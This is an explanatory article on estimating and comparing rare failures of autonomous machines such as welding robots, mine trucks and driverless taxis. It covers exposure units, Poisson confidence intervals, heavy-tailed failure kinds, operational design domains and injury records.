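# Rare failures of autonomous systems in controlled and open environments, and how to estimate and compare them

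## What a failure tail is and what must be fixed before measuring it

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Factories have used such machines for decades, some mines and metro lines use them, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. A mature system works correctly nearly all the time, so assessing its safety mostly means assessing its rare failures. A system's failure tail is the set of these rare failures, described by how often they occur and how many kinds there are. Both depend heavily on where the machine works.

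A welding robot works in a fenced cell with one gate. Opening the gate stops the arm, and every part arrives in the same position. In one rare failure, someone might bypass the gate switch, and the arm might then strike a technician who has gone in to clear a jam. In another, a part might sit crooked in its clamp, so that the arm drives the welding gun into it. An engineer could list a good share of the other rare failures before the cell started operating.

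A driverless taxi can hit a cyclist who comes out from behind a delivery van, and an engineer would have listed that failure too. But Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew (2026) that a car may also have to interpret someone walking down the street carrying a disco ball.

### Frequency, variety and severity

People use "the tail" for three different quantities. Frequency is the number of failures per unit of operation, counting all kinds together. Variety is the number of kinds of failure and how the total frequency is spread among them. Severity is how bad the outcome is, from a spoiled weld or a scraped bumper to a death.

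Severe outcomes are much rarer than minor ones. US roads had 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Waymo staff (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues). Minor crashes supply far more data, but *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations from a working group of industry, insurance and academic researchers, advises caution in using them to draw conclusions about severe crashes. Minor and serious crashes share some causes but not all, or not in the same proportions, so a given percentage cut in minor crashes does not imply the same cut in serious ones.

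The variety of failures is measured separately from their frequency. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between automated and human-driven vehicles, given that a crash has happened, so it needs a fixed list of crash types but no mileage data. No standard list exists for the rare and difficult situations that engineers call corner cases or edge cases, and *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) identifies the lack of shared definitions as an obstacle to comparing studies.

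An example from Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* shows why it is hard to list the kinds of failure. If a person rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Pedestrians, poles and signs are all common in training data, and only the combination changes the right action. An assessor who files errors in both situations under "misread stop sign" counts one kind of failure, while an assessor with a finer list counts two. Comparing the variety of two systems' failures therefore means little unless the assessor sorts both sets at the same level of detail.

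### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could have happened. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary*, written for reliability work on nuclear plants, also calls it "time at risk" and requires a stated unit.

The right unit for the welding robot depends on the failure. Bad welds should be counted per weld. Injuries should be counted per hour that a person is within reach of the arm, since the robot cannot hurt anyone in an empty cell. Suppose technicians spend ten minutes per shift within reach, with two eight-hour shifts a day and 250 working days a year. Each year then has 4,000 hours of production but only about 83 hours in which an injury is possible. Dividing injuries by production hours would understate the risk per hour of standing near the robot by a factor of almost fifty.

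For driverless taxis, the denominator is usually missing. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires operators to report crashes but not miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses NHTSA's file to count 254 Waymo crashes in San Francisco and 74 in Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. Austin had fewer crashes, but Waymo had also driven less than a quarter as many miles there. By March 2026 it had driven 15.8 million miles without a human driver in Austin and 67.1 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. A crash rate requires crashes and miles from the same period and place, so these crash counts can't simply be divided by these miles. The counts cover eleven months, while the mileage runs from the start of service.

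Miles are an imperfect unit of exposure even when they match. Scanlon and colleagues borrow a test from insurance, which says that an exposure unit should be proportional to expected loss, objective, and inexpensive to verify. Miles are objective and inexpensive to verify, but they track expected loss less closely. The same paper cites an analysis of an automated fleet in San Francisco that was first tested in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After commercial launch, the fleet moved toward denser streets, and the human crash rate in the areas it drove was then over 30% above the county average. A fleet's crash rate per mile can therefore rise because of where it drives, even if it drives as well as before.

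Scanlon and colleagues recommend reporting failures per mile rather than miles per failure, because the same difference in miles per failure can correspond to different reductions in the failure rate. In their example, one system travels 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. The difference is 250,000 miles in both cases, but the first system has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. Rates per mile for separate kinds of failure also sum to the total rate.

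### Counting rare events

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that failures happen independently of each other and at a constant rate. If the rate is λ per unit of exposure and the system accumulates T units, the expected number of failures is λT, and the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!

Small counts can vary a lot by chance. In its first million miles without a human driver, Waymo (2023) had two collisions of the kind drivers would typically report to police, which gives a natural estimate of two per million miles. If that were the true rate, another million miles would bring no such collisions about 14% of the time and five or more about 5% of the time.

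A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of rates. For two events in a million miles the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 per million. The upper end is the rate at which a count as low as two would have a probability of only 2.5%; the lower end is the rate at which a count as high as two would be equally unlikely. The ends differ by a factor of thirty. With 200 events in 100 million miles the estimate is still two per million, and the interval shrinks to roughly 1.7 to 2.3. (A count of zero needs a bound of its own, which a later section derives.)

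Idaho National Laboratory explains that the 95% confidence level describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If an assessor repeatedly collected data and computed an interval this way each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Any single interval either contains the true rate or does not, so 95% is not the probability that it does.

The assumptions of a constant failure rate and independent failures are both doubtful. Roltsch (2024), a reliability engineer, says testers assume a constant rate because it is expedient. Software updates and moves to busier streets change the rate. Failures are not independent when one cause affects many machines at once. Interviewed by Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman asks what happens when all the traffic lights in a city go out. If 98% of the cars cope, a fleet of 1,000 still has about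 20 in trouble at the same moment. Those 20 failures provide roughly as much information about how often such events happen as a single failure would, so entering them in the formula as 20 separate events makes the interval far too narrow. It is safer to count the outage once and record its size separately.

### A heavy tail of kinds

The Poisson formula gives the same answer whether failures are all of one kind or of thousands of kinds, but the number of kinds matters when engineers try to fix the failures.

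A heavy tail of kinds means that very many kinds of failure, each extremely rare, together make up much of the total frequency of failure. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two vehicles using invented numbers. Each vehicle meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average and drives a billion test miles, so each meets about 1,000 surprises.

| | Few kinds | Heavy tail of kinds |
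|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | once per 100 million miles | once per 100 billion miles |
| Seen in a billion miles | all of them, about 10 times each | about 1% of them |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | very many, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |

Testing and repair almost completely fix the first vehicle but improve the second by only 1%, after about the same number of failures and roughly ten times as many fixes.

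Whether real roads resemble the right-hand column is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. There is a reason to expect that they do, though. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, attribute what engineers loosely call the long-tail challenge to a combination of two causes. Dangerous events are rare, so most driving data contain little information about them. Describing a driving situation also takes a great many variables (weather, road layout, the behaviour of every other road user), so the possible combinations multiply faster than anyone can collect examples.

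### From the fenced cell to any road

The number of combinations a machine can meet depends on the conditions it works in. For vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, gives the consensus definition as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These include geography, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

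According to the University of York's guidance *Defining the operating environment*, a developer should show that the vehicle is safe within the domain's stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by handing over to a driver or stopping in a way that keeps risk low. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough inside the domain may have to narrow the domain.

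An operator has less control when it only chooses a domain than when it controls the environment. In a controlled environment, the operator decides who and what may enter, how the place is laid out and when it changes. People and things outside the operator's control can enter and change an open environment. A taxi company that keeps its cars off the road in snow still can't keep unusual objects, such as disco balls, off the pavement.

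Most workplaces lie between the two. In the fenced cell, the operator controls nearly everything. On a warehouse floor, robots may share the space with trained staff, and goods fall off shelves. A mine can restrict entry to people who know the traffic rules, but rain and digging keep changing its roads. A driverless metro admits thousands of strangers, but only to platforms and trains, and tries to keep them off the track. On mapped city streets, the company still chooses the streets and the hours but has almost no control over who else is there. At the far end is a car that could drive anywhere, a "level 5" system whose domain ISO (2023) calls unlimited in its standard for specifying these domains. The order is rough, since a metro is less selective than a mine about whom it admits but stricter about where they can go. The next section explains how each restriction shortens the tail.

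### What to write down first

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that assessors too often start with the data they have and only then ask what they can conclude from it. They propose an "evaluation contract", in which assessors start from the claim and decide in advance what evidence would support it. The table shows how one assessor might fill in, for each of the two machines, the four entries that matter most for a failure tail.

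| Choice | Welding robot | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome that counts as a failure | the arm touches a person | a crash that causes any injury |
| Exposure unit | hours with a person within reach | miles with no human driver |
| Software version | controller program and safety settings | driving software and sensor generation |
| Operating conditions | production and maintenance, recorded separately | named city, road types, hours, weather |

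Estimates of how much safer an autonomous system is than human drivers can depend heavily on which outcome is counted. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its mileage through June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a separate analysis by Teoh and colleagues that found a 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes. Methods and periods differ between the two analyses, but a percentage reduction is ambiguous unless the outcome is stated. The minimum severity for counting a crash also matters. When Scanlon and colleagues wrote in 2024, NHTSA's order covered crashes with any property damage, and in one Waymo data set that they discuss, 48% of the crashes changed the vehicle's speed by less than an estimated 1 mph. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so counting crashed vehicles gives a national rate 1.8 times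 as high as counting crashes, and several published comparisons have compared a crashed-vehicle rate with a crash rate.

Software version is the hardest condition for assessors to hold fixed. The crash file behind the San Francisco and Austin counts contains three versions of Waymo's system in under a year. Analysing each version separately gives the clearest result but leaves the fewest miles to base it on. Pooling them adds miles, but the result is then an average over systems that may no longer be on the road. Scanlon and colleagues note that it is also unclear how large a change must be to count as a new version. They advise fixing the reporting window before any analysis, because an assessor who chooses it afterwards can pick the period with the most flattering result.

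A claim about failure probability must state the operating conditions, because the probability holds only for those conditions. The assurance company DNV says in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the guarantee from its own statistical method depends on having the right distribution of operating conditions. BSI (2023), the British standards body, distinguishes a vehicle's design domain from the place where a company deploys it, which may include conditions outside that domain. An assessor therefore has to decide in advance whether to count a crash in fog when the design domain excludes fog. Leaving the crash out would hide the vehicle's failure to detect the fog and stop, which the developer undertook to show it could do. If the assessor counts the crash, the exposure must also include the miles driven in fog.

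## How controlling an environment removes kinds of failure

An engineer can deal with a kind of failure by repairing the machine or by preventing the situation that causes it. A repair usually has to wait until somebody has seen the failure or thought of it, but prevention can also work against situations nobody has imagined. For example, a fence that keeps out the pedestrian with the disco ball also keeps out other visitors nobody anticipated. In controlled environments, most of this prevention comes from six restrictions. Public roads have only partial substitutes for them, and some failures remain even with all six in place.

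### The six restrictions

Fences and interlocks (switches that stop the machine when someone opens the gate) keep people away from the moving machine. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, assumes a workplace that excludes the public and admits only working adults (ISO, 2025). A robot arm in a closed cell can't hit a child or a cyclist, so nobody has to predict how they will move. A driverless car has to detect each person, predict what they will do and leave enough room. But people still have to enter the cell sometimes. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, lists setting, fault clearance, cleaning and maintenance among the jobs that need manual intervention, and robots have killed people during such work.

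Limiting an environment to a short list of objects removes most recognition failures. The welding robot handles a few types of part, and anything else in the cell is there by mistake. The cell can still contain familiar objects in the wrong state, such as a crooked part or a dropped wrench. Developers of driverless cars rely instead on large training datasets and on remote assistants, people in a control room whom a car can contact for help.

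Fixed layout and lighting help because small changes in an image can cause a neural network to make errors. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) reports that blur, defocus and haze all caused significant problems in tests of perception systems. Autonomous cars compensate with detailed maps and several types of sensor, but a map can be wrong or missing. Controlled environments still vary in some ways. Indoors, lamps fail and lenses get dirty, and open-pit mines also have rain and dust.

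An employer can also train the people who remain, and tell them where to walk and what to wear. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction zones. A mine can give everyone the same jacket and check that its trucks detect people wearing it. Traffic law imposes some similar rules on the road, but it can't make young children predictable. Trained people, however, learn how to get round the safeguards. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) notes that designers must now minimise any motive for doing so.

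In a controlled environment, things change only with permission, so the operator can test a new part or floor plan before the robot encounters it. On open roads, a city can close a lane without asking the autonomous taxi company. Local customs also change road conditions, and Koopman lists parking chairs, Halloween, and students who run across a busy road from the bus just before classes start. Even in a controlled environment, an approved change can be made badly. IFA warns that people who modify or repair a machine may no longer have the details of its original design in mind.

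The last restriction is to operate only in settings where stopping is nearly always safe. It is the most general of the six because it also works on failures that nobody has listed. If the machine can detect that something is wrong, it can stop, so an unknown problem reduces production but hurts no one. Koopman describes a common design with two parts, a "doer" and a "checker". The doer is complicated software that nobody fully trusts. The checker is a simpler program, built to a higher standard, that stops the doer when it leaves a region defined as safe. In a welding cell, the checker may only have to read a gate switch. On a street, it would have to locate people, which is the same task the doer might get wrong.

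Even in a factory, some stops are dangerous. A power failure can let a raised load fall, and a stopped machine can keep someone's hand trapped. A mine truck that loses its radio link can stop by itself, but it then blocks a haul road, and the control room may not know why it stopped. Stopping is much more dangerous in a motorway lane or on a level crossing. A car therefore needs what ISO (2023) calls a minimal risk manoeuvre, which might mean pulling over before it stops, and it often needs a remote assistant as well. Koopman points out several ways this assistance can fail. The car may not recognise that it needs help, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene, and the car usually can't tell if the assistant's answer is wrong.

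### What the factory standards promise

A fence protects people only if the interlock on its gate works. A safety function is one complete protective action, such as stopping the arm when the gate opens, and it includes the switch, the logic and the motor drive. ISO 10218 sets out which safety functions a robot must have. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2025 edition for robot makers requires more than 20, up from a few in 2011. A second standard, ISO 13849, grades how reliable the controls behind each function must be.

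The grades are called performance levels and run from a to e. Level d means at least 10⁻⁷ but fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, according to a summary by the safety publisher Certifico. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for almost every safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 edition sets a default level for each function, with level d for the protective stop that a gate triggers and level c for the emergency stop button. A designer can depart from the default after a fuller risk assessment.

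IFA describes how a designer can work out the required level from how bad the injury would be, how much people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. In the welding cell from the previous section, the arm can kill and is too fast to dodge. Technicians are within reach for only about 2% of each shift, which counts as low exposure as long as they don't go in more than once every 15 minutes. The required level is therefore d.

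At 4,000 hours of production a year, level d allows one dangerous failure of the gate stop every 250 to 2,500 years. A company with 1,000 such cells should expect between 0.4 and 4 of these failures a year.

These are rates of dangerous failures, not accidents. A dangerous failure means that the arm would keep moving if someone opened the gate. It causes an injury only if someone opens the gate before anybody finds the fault and is then in the arm's path, so injuries from this cause should be rarer than the failures. But people also get hurt when the gate stop has not failed, because someone has taped down the switch or the designer put the fence too close to the arm. The rates leave out those cases, so they give neither an upper nor a lower limit on injuries per hour.

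The calculated failure rate also depends on how the designer defines the safety function. IFA gives the example of a gate that stops five drives, only two of which can hurt someone standing at the gate. Suppose the switch and logic together contribute 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour and each drive contributes 2 × 10⁻⁷. Counting all five drives gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high for level d, but counting only the two dangerous ones gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, which meets level d for the same machine. IFA reasonably recommends counting only hazardous movements, but an assessor comparing two figures should check that both designers did so.

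ISO 13849-1 covers conventional controls much better than learned ones. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence, so a designer who replaced a gate switch with a neural network that looks for people would find no rules written for the network.

### Repairing a short tail and a long one

Koopman's two hypothetical vehicles from the previous section can show how much restricting an environment helps compared with testing and repair. Both vehicles encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles. These surprises are spread evenly over 100 kinds for the first vehicle and 100,000 for the second.

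Under the Poisson model, the probability of not meeting a given kind in T miles is e^(−λT), where λ is the rate of that kind. If there are N kinds and engineers perfectly repair every kind they meet, the expected rate of surprises afterwards is

remaining rate = N × λ × e^(−λT)

In a billion test miles, the first vehicle encounters each kind of failure ten times on average. The chance of missing any given kind is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so the test has a more than 99.5% chance of revealing all 100 kinds. After the repairs, the vehicle probably has none of them left.

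For the second vehicle, λT is only 0.01, so engineers see and repair about 995 kinds of failure and about 99,005 remain. Together, the remaining kinds cause failures at 99% of the original rate, which gives Koopman's figure of 1.01 million miles between surprises.

More testing improves the second vehicle very slowly. Halving its failure rate would take 69 billion miles and 50,000 repairs, compared with 69 million miles and 50 repairs for the first. Koopman estimates that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world, so 69 billion miles would be about 1,700 round trips.

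Suppose an operator restricted the second vehicle's surroundings so that nine-tenths of the kinds of failure could not occur. The rate would immediately fall to one surprise per 10 million miles, and nobody would need to know which 90,000 kinds had been removed. The six restrictions remove kinds of failure in this way, which testing cannot do.

The first vehicle resembles a machine in a fenced cell, and the second a car on public streets. Koopman's figures come from a model that gives every kind of surprise the same frequency and assumes that repairs work. In reality, some kinds are much more common than others, so early testing brings quick gains that then slow down. Repairs can also fail. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. If half of all repairs failed, even the first vehicle would reach only one surprise per two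 million miles.

### How ordinary things make new kinds

Koopman's stop-sign example depended on whether the pole was fixed in the ground or held in a worker's hand. He gives similar examples. A crossing guard's paddle means "stay stopped" only when the guard holds it out, not when it hangs at the guard's side. A student may wear a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it, and the car has to ignore the sign but still respond to the student.

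Ten types of object can form 120 groups of three, and a hundred types can form 161,700. Most of these groups are harmless, but an operator who reduces the number of types from a hundred to ten cuts the number of groups by a factor of more than a thousand.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, applies the same reasoning to a machine's internal parts. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six of them can interact to cause a failure, the essay counts 100⁶, or a trillion, possible sources of failure. That figure is too high because it counts the same six subsystems again for every order they can come in. There are about 1.2 billion different sets of six, which is still far too many to fix one by one.

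### Whether the tail is really heavy

Readers of that essay raised two objections. One is that real tails have a limit. An insurer's losses may follow a steep curve for years, but they can't exceed the sum of its policies. The author agrees that the size of a disaster is limited, but replies that the trouble comes from the number of unrelated rare events. There could be a cutoff there too, because combinations beyond a certain rarity might contribute almost nothing even when added together. As one reader wrote, a large number of possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". Nobody in the discussion has data on where such a cutoff would lie.

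The other objection seems stronger the more kinds of failure one repair can remove. The same reader thinks that real failures look more like a car mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one than like six subsystems interacting. That confusion could cause trouble on any street, in any weather and with any bicycle.

Koopman's arithmetic changes a great deal if different kinds of surprise share causes. Suppose the second vehicle's 100,000 kinds come from 1,000 causes, with 100 kinds each. Each cause then produces a surprise once per billion miles. A billion-mile test reveals about 63% of the causes, and repairing them leaves one surprise per 2.7 million miles instead of one per 1.01 million. With only 100 causes, testing and repair would work as well for the second vehicle as for the first. The benefit of repair therefore depends on how many causes engineers must fix separately,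 however many situations an assessor can describe.

Mobileye, which sells driving systems, says it can find such causes with an AI agent called Meteor. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes how Meteor examines a driving model's failures and proposes an explanation for each. In one example, the model seemed to recognise a person only when the head, torso and legs were visible. Meteor then searches millions of hours of driving for similar cases, such as legs hidden by a car bonnet or a body under draped clothing, and can generate more if it finds too few. If the model does much worse on these cases than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and the examples go into the training data. The paper concludes that the long tail of rare cases is huge but "enumerable".

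They also argue that collecting more data won't be enough. If errors fall with the tenth root of the amount of data, cutting them from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data. A companion paper, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), derives such slow learning from a heavy tail. Noise from common situations with several right answers obscures the rare ones, so a situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many examples. The proof covers only a small network and a data set constructed for the proof, so it shows how a heavy tail could slow learning but not how heavy the tail of real driving is.

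Mobileye has a commercial interest in both halves of the argument, since its rivals rely more on scale and it offers the alternative. The post includes no failure rates from before and after Meteor's repairs, and no count of the causes found. Its examples make shared causes more believable. But an agent that searches recorded driving can only start from failures the model has already shown, and being able to name a kind of failure once it appears doesn't mean the list of kinds is complete.

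Koopman's position allows for shared causes. In 2018, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* acknowledged that generalising from observed data to whole classes of unusual situations would help. By 2026 he thought training would probably not solve the tail problem in the foreseeable future, partly because the world keeps changing. He adds that developers need to catch only enough rare cases for people to accept the remaining risk.

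Direct measurements are scarce. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, find that a simple power law describes the random variation in both human and automated driving, including its rare extremes. But the distribution of extreme behaviour, such as unusually hard braking, doesn't reveal how many different causes it has. A better test is whether new kinds of failure keep appearing as mileage increases, which statisticians have methods for estimating.

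Kinds of failure on public roads probably have a heavy tail, though current evidence doesn't prove it. The tail is probably shorter if we count causes rather than situations. Restricting the environment helps whether or not the tail is heavy, but it helps more if it is.

### A checklist for how bounded a setting is

ISO 34503, the standard for describing where an automated vehicle is meant to work, is a better starting point for comparing two sites than the labels "controlled" and "open", which are too coarse. It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, temporary structures), environmental conditions (weather, dust, light, data connections) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). A description can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in certain circumstances. The boundaries should be objective, so a limit on rain should be stated in millimetres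 per hour rather than as "light rain".

ISO intended the list for road vehicles, but most of it applies to other machines. The table adds permission, stopping and frequency, which are needed to judge rare failures because the same object is less of a problem if the operator decides when it appears.

| What to write down | Welding cell | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enter, and who decides | trained staff, through one gate | anyone |
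| Which objects can appear | listed parts and tools | no complete list |
| Layout | fixed | mapped, but others alter it |
| Light, weather and dust | indoor, nearly constant | limits on when to drive |
| What happens if communications fail | the arm stops | the car loses its remote assistants |
| Who can change any of this, and with what notice | the operator, after a review | city, builders, residents, often with none |
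| Where a stop is unsafe | with a load raised or a person trapped | live lanes, level crossings, fire station exits |
| How often each condition occurs, and which occur together | from production records | from driving data, with gaps |

The frequency row is easy to skip, but measured accuracy depends on how often each kind of input appears in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86%. Both calculations are correct, but neither sample matches the mix of animals the classifier will meet in use. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, its accuracy is 90.7%.

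In a proposal published in September 2026, Wiesbrock models the whole operating environment as a probability distribution. An engineer first divides the environment into classes, which for an automatic train could combine the type of line, the curvature of the track, the distance to a signal and the weather. The engineer then estimates how common each feature is and describes which features tend to occur together, and an algorithm calculates the probability of every combination. Testers can draw cases from this distribution or use it to reweight existing results. The classes should be fine enough that the system is equally likely to fail anywhere within a class, though Wiesbrock admits this is hardly possible to achieve systematically.

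The method suits a railway better than a street. Wiesbrock notes that the space close to the track, where an obstacle matters most, is easier to describe than a road scene. The probabilities of the classes the engineer lists must add up to one, so a situation missing from the list gets no probability. ISO accepts that no practical description of a design domain will cover everything a vehicle can meet. An assessor who uses such a model for a city therefore needs a separate estimate for the situations it leaves out.

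## The record in factories, mines and driverless metros

Records from factories, mines and driverless metros appear to contain short lists of recurring failures, as we would expect if restricting an environment removes kinds of failure. But most of these records come from agencies that count injuries, so they leave out failures that happen when no one is present, such as a robot arm swinging the wrong way in an empty cell.

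### Factory robots

The fullest account of deaths is *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), which identifies 41 deaths over those 26 years. Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), used the national census of fatal work injuries, which combines death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. The census has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read every match to confirm that a robot had played a part.

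Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths and mobile ones for seven. In 32 cases (78%), the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. Maintenance appears in 24 descriptions (59%). Only 17 of those specify the type, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. People often do these jobs on a machine that has just stopped, and a paused robot can look exactly like one with its power off. Layne also describes a worker who was pulling debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker.

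In many of these deaths, the robot probably operated as programmed, but the measures for keeping people away from it, or for keeping its power off while they were close, failed. An assessor who counted only robot malfunctions could miss many of these deaths.

Injuries in South Korea follow a similar pattern. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, collected 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019. In 88% of them, the robot either caught or crushed part of the body (191 accidents) or collided with the person (134). Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents and operation for 46%, but those during operation mostly happened in abnormal situations, such as when a worker removed a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. The paper attributes 237 accidents to unsafe behaviour, most often entering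 a dangerous place, but this doesn't explain why the robot could still move with somebody there. It also notes that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, though this compares counts rather than rates.

The US keeps a separate record of severe injuries that aren't fatal. Since 2015, OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, has required employers to report within 24 hours any amputation, loss of an eye or admission to hospital. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports up to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, which mainly led to finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mainly led to fractures of the legs and feet. The reports cover only employers under federal OSHA, and some states run their own programmes.

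The largest and newest dataset comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,076 claims to the state's insurer. About 85% were for injuries that kept the worker off the job for a week or less. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of claims, overexertion 21%, and slips, trips and falls 11%. These causes look more varied than those in the death counts, but not all of them are failures of an autonomous system. A back strained while lifting a robot component, for example, is counted because the claim mentions a robot.

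Suresh and colleagues classify 76% of the claims as "collaborative", but this doesn't show that most injuries came from the newer robots built to work beside people without a fence. The reviewers used the label for applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, which conventional robots also do, and the claims start more than a decade before the 2012 and 2016 standards for collaborative robots that the paper mentions. For 55% of the claims, the description was too vague to tell whether the robot had a cage.

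Mobile robots make up 6% of the Ohio claims, 17% of Layne's deaths and 30% of the severe accidents found by Sanders and colleagues. The highest share comes from the most recent source, but the three sources also differ in how severe the cases are and in who has to report them, and none records how many mobile robots were in use. The higher share therefore may not reflect a growing problem in warehouses.

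Missing exposure is the main weakness of all the factory data. Layne counts 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the second 13, while robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 a year to 400,000. In Ohio, claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Both facts suggest that the risk per robot went down, though the installation figures are not for the US alone, and Suresh and colleagues could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. Their file also leaves out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and those are likely to include some of the heaviest users of robots. The best denominator for injuries would be hours with a person within reach, and none of these studies has it. (A later section tries a rough conversion of robot deaths to an hourly rate.)

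### Three counts of robot deaths

In 2017 NIOSH announced that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne, also at NIOSH, later found 41 between 1992 and 2017. Nine of those 41 occurred between 2013 and 2017, so Layne's method would give between 32 and 41 deaths for 1992 to 2015. The earlier count is therefore 1.5 to 1.9 times as high for the same years and country.

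The announcement gives no method, so nobody outside NIOSH can trace the extra 20 or more deaths. Layne's rules show how such a gap can arise. They exclude a death if the description mentions a robot only as part of the victim's usual job. They include a death if a robot arm knocks someone into a second machine that kills them, or if a worker falls from a height while maintaining a robot. Another researcher could reasonably decide any of these cases differently. Researchers also have to decide whether an automated press or a driverless forklift is a robot, and Layne says no succinct or unambiguous definition exists. Layne expects the count of 41 to be too low, partly because the search left out terms such as "manipulator" and "autonomous mobile robot".

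Anandan (2015), in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, gives a third count, from a search of OSHA's incident reports, of 37 accidents and 27 deaths between 1984 and 2013. Such searches can also include irrelevant cases. For example, OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include an employee who died of natural causes in April 2023.

Treating Layne's 41 deaths as a Poisson count gives a 95% interval of about 29 to 56 for the expected number. NIOSH's earlier figure of 61 is outside it. The interval covers only chance variation, and the choice of which deaths to count can change the estimate by more than that. When the event is this rare, a list of the borderline cases is worth publishing along with the total.

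### Driverless trucks at one mine

Mines come closer to providing a proper failure rate because they log how long their trucks drive. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) analyses 998 haul truck incidents at a mine in Western Australia that was replacing drivers with automation. The data run from the 2014 financial year to 2018, and the mine had both driven and automated trucks for much of that time.

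| | Manual trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours driven | 968 | 866 |
| Injured drivers or technicians | 136 | 3 |
| Two most common incident types | driver injury (24%), contact with another machine (24%) | leaving the assigned lane (44%), detecting a possible collision (31%) |
| Most common hazard | driver unaware of the situation (25%) | wet or slippery road (27%) |

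The driverless rate is 11% lower, but a gap of that size could be chance. For two Poisson counts, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is roughly √(1/566 + 1/432), or 0.064. This gives the ratio of 0.89 a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.01, which just includes 1, the value for no difference. Wet weather and network faults can cause several incidents at once, so an interval that accounted for this clustering would be wider.

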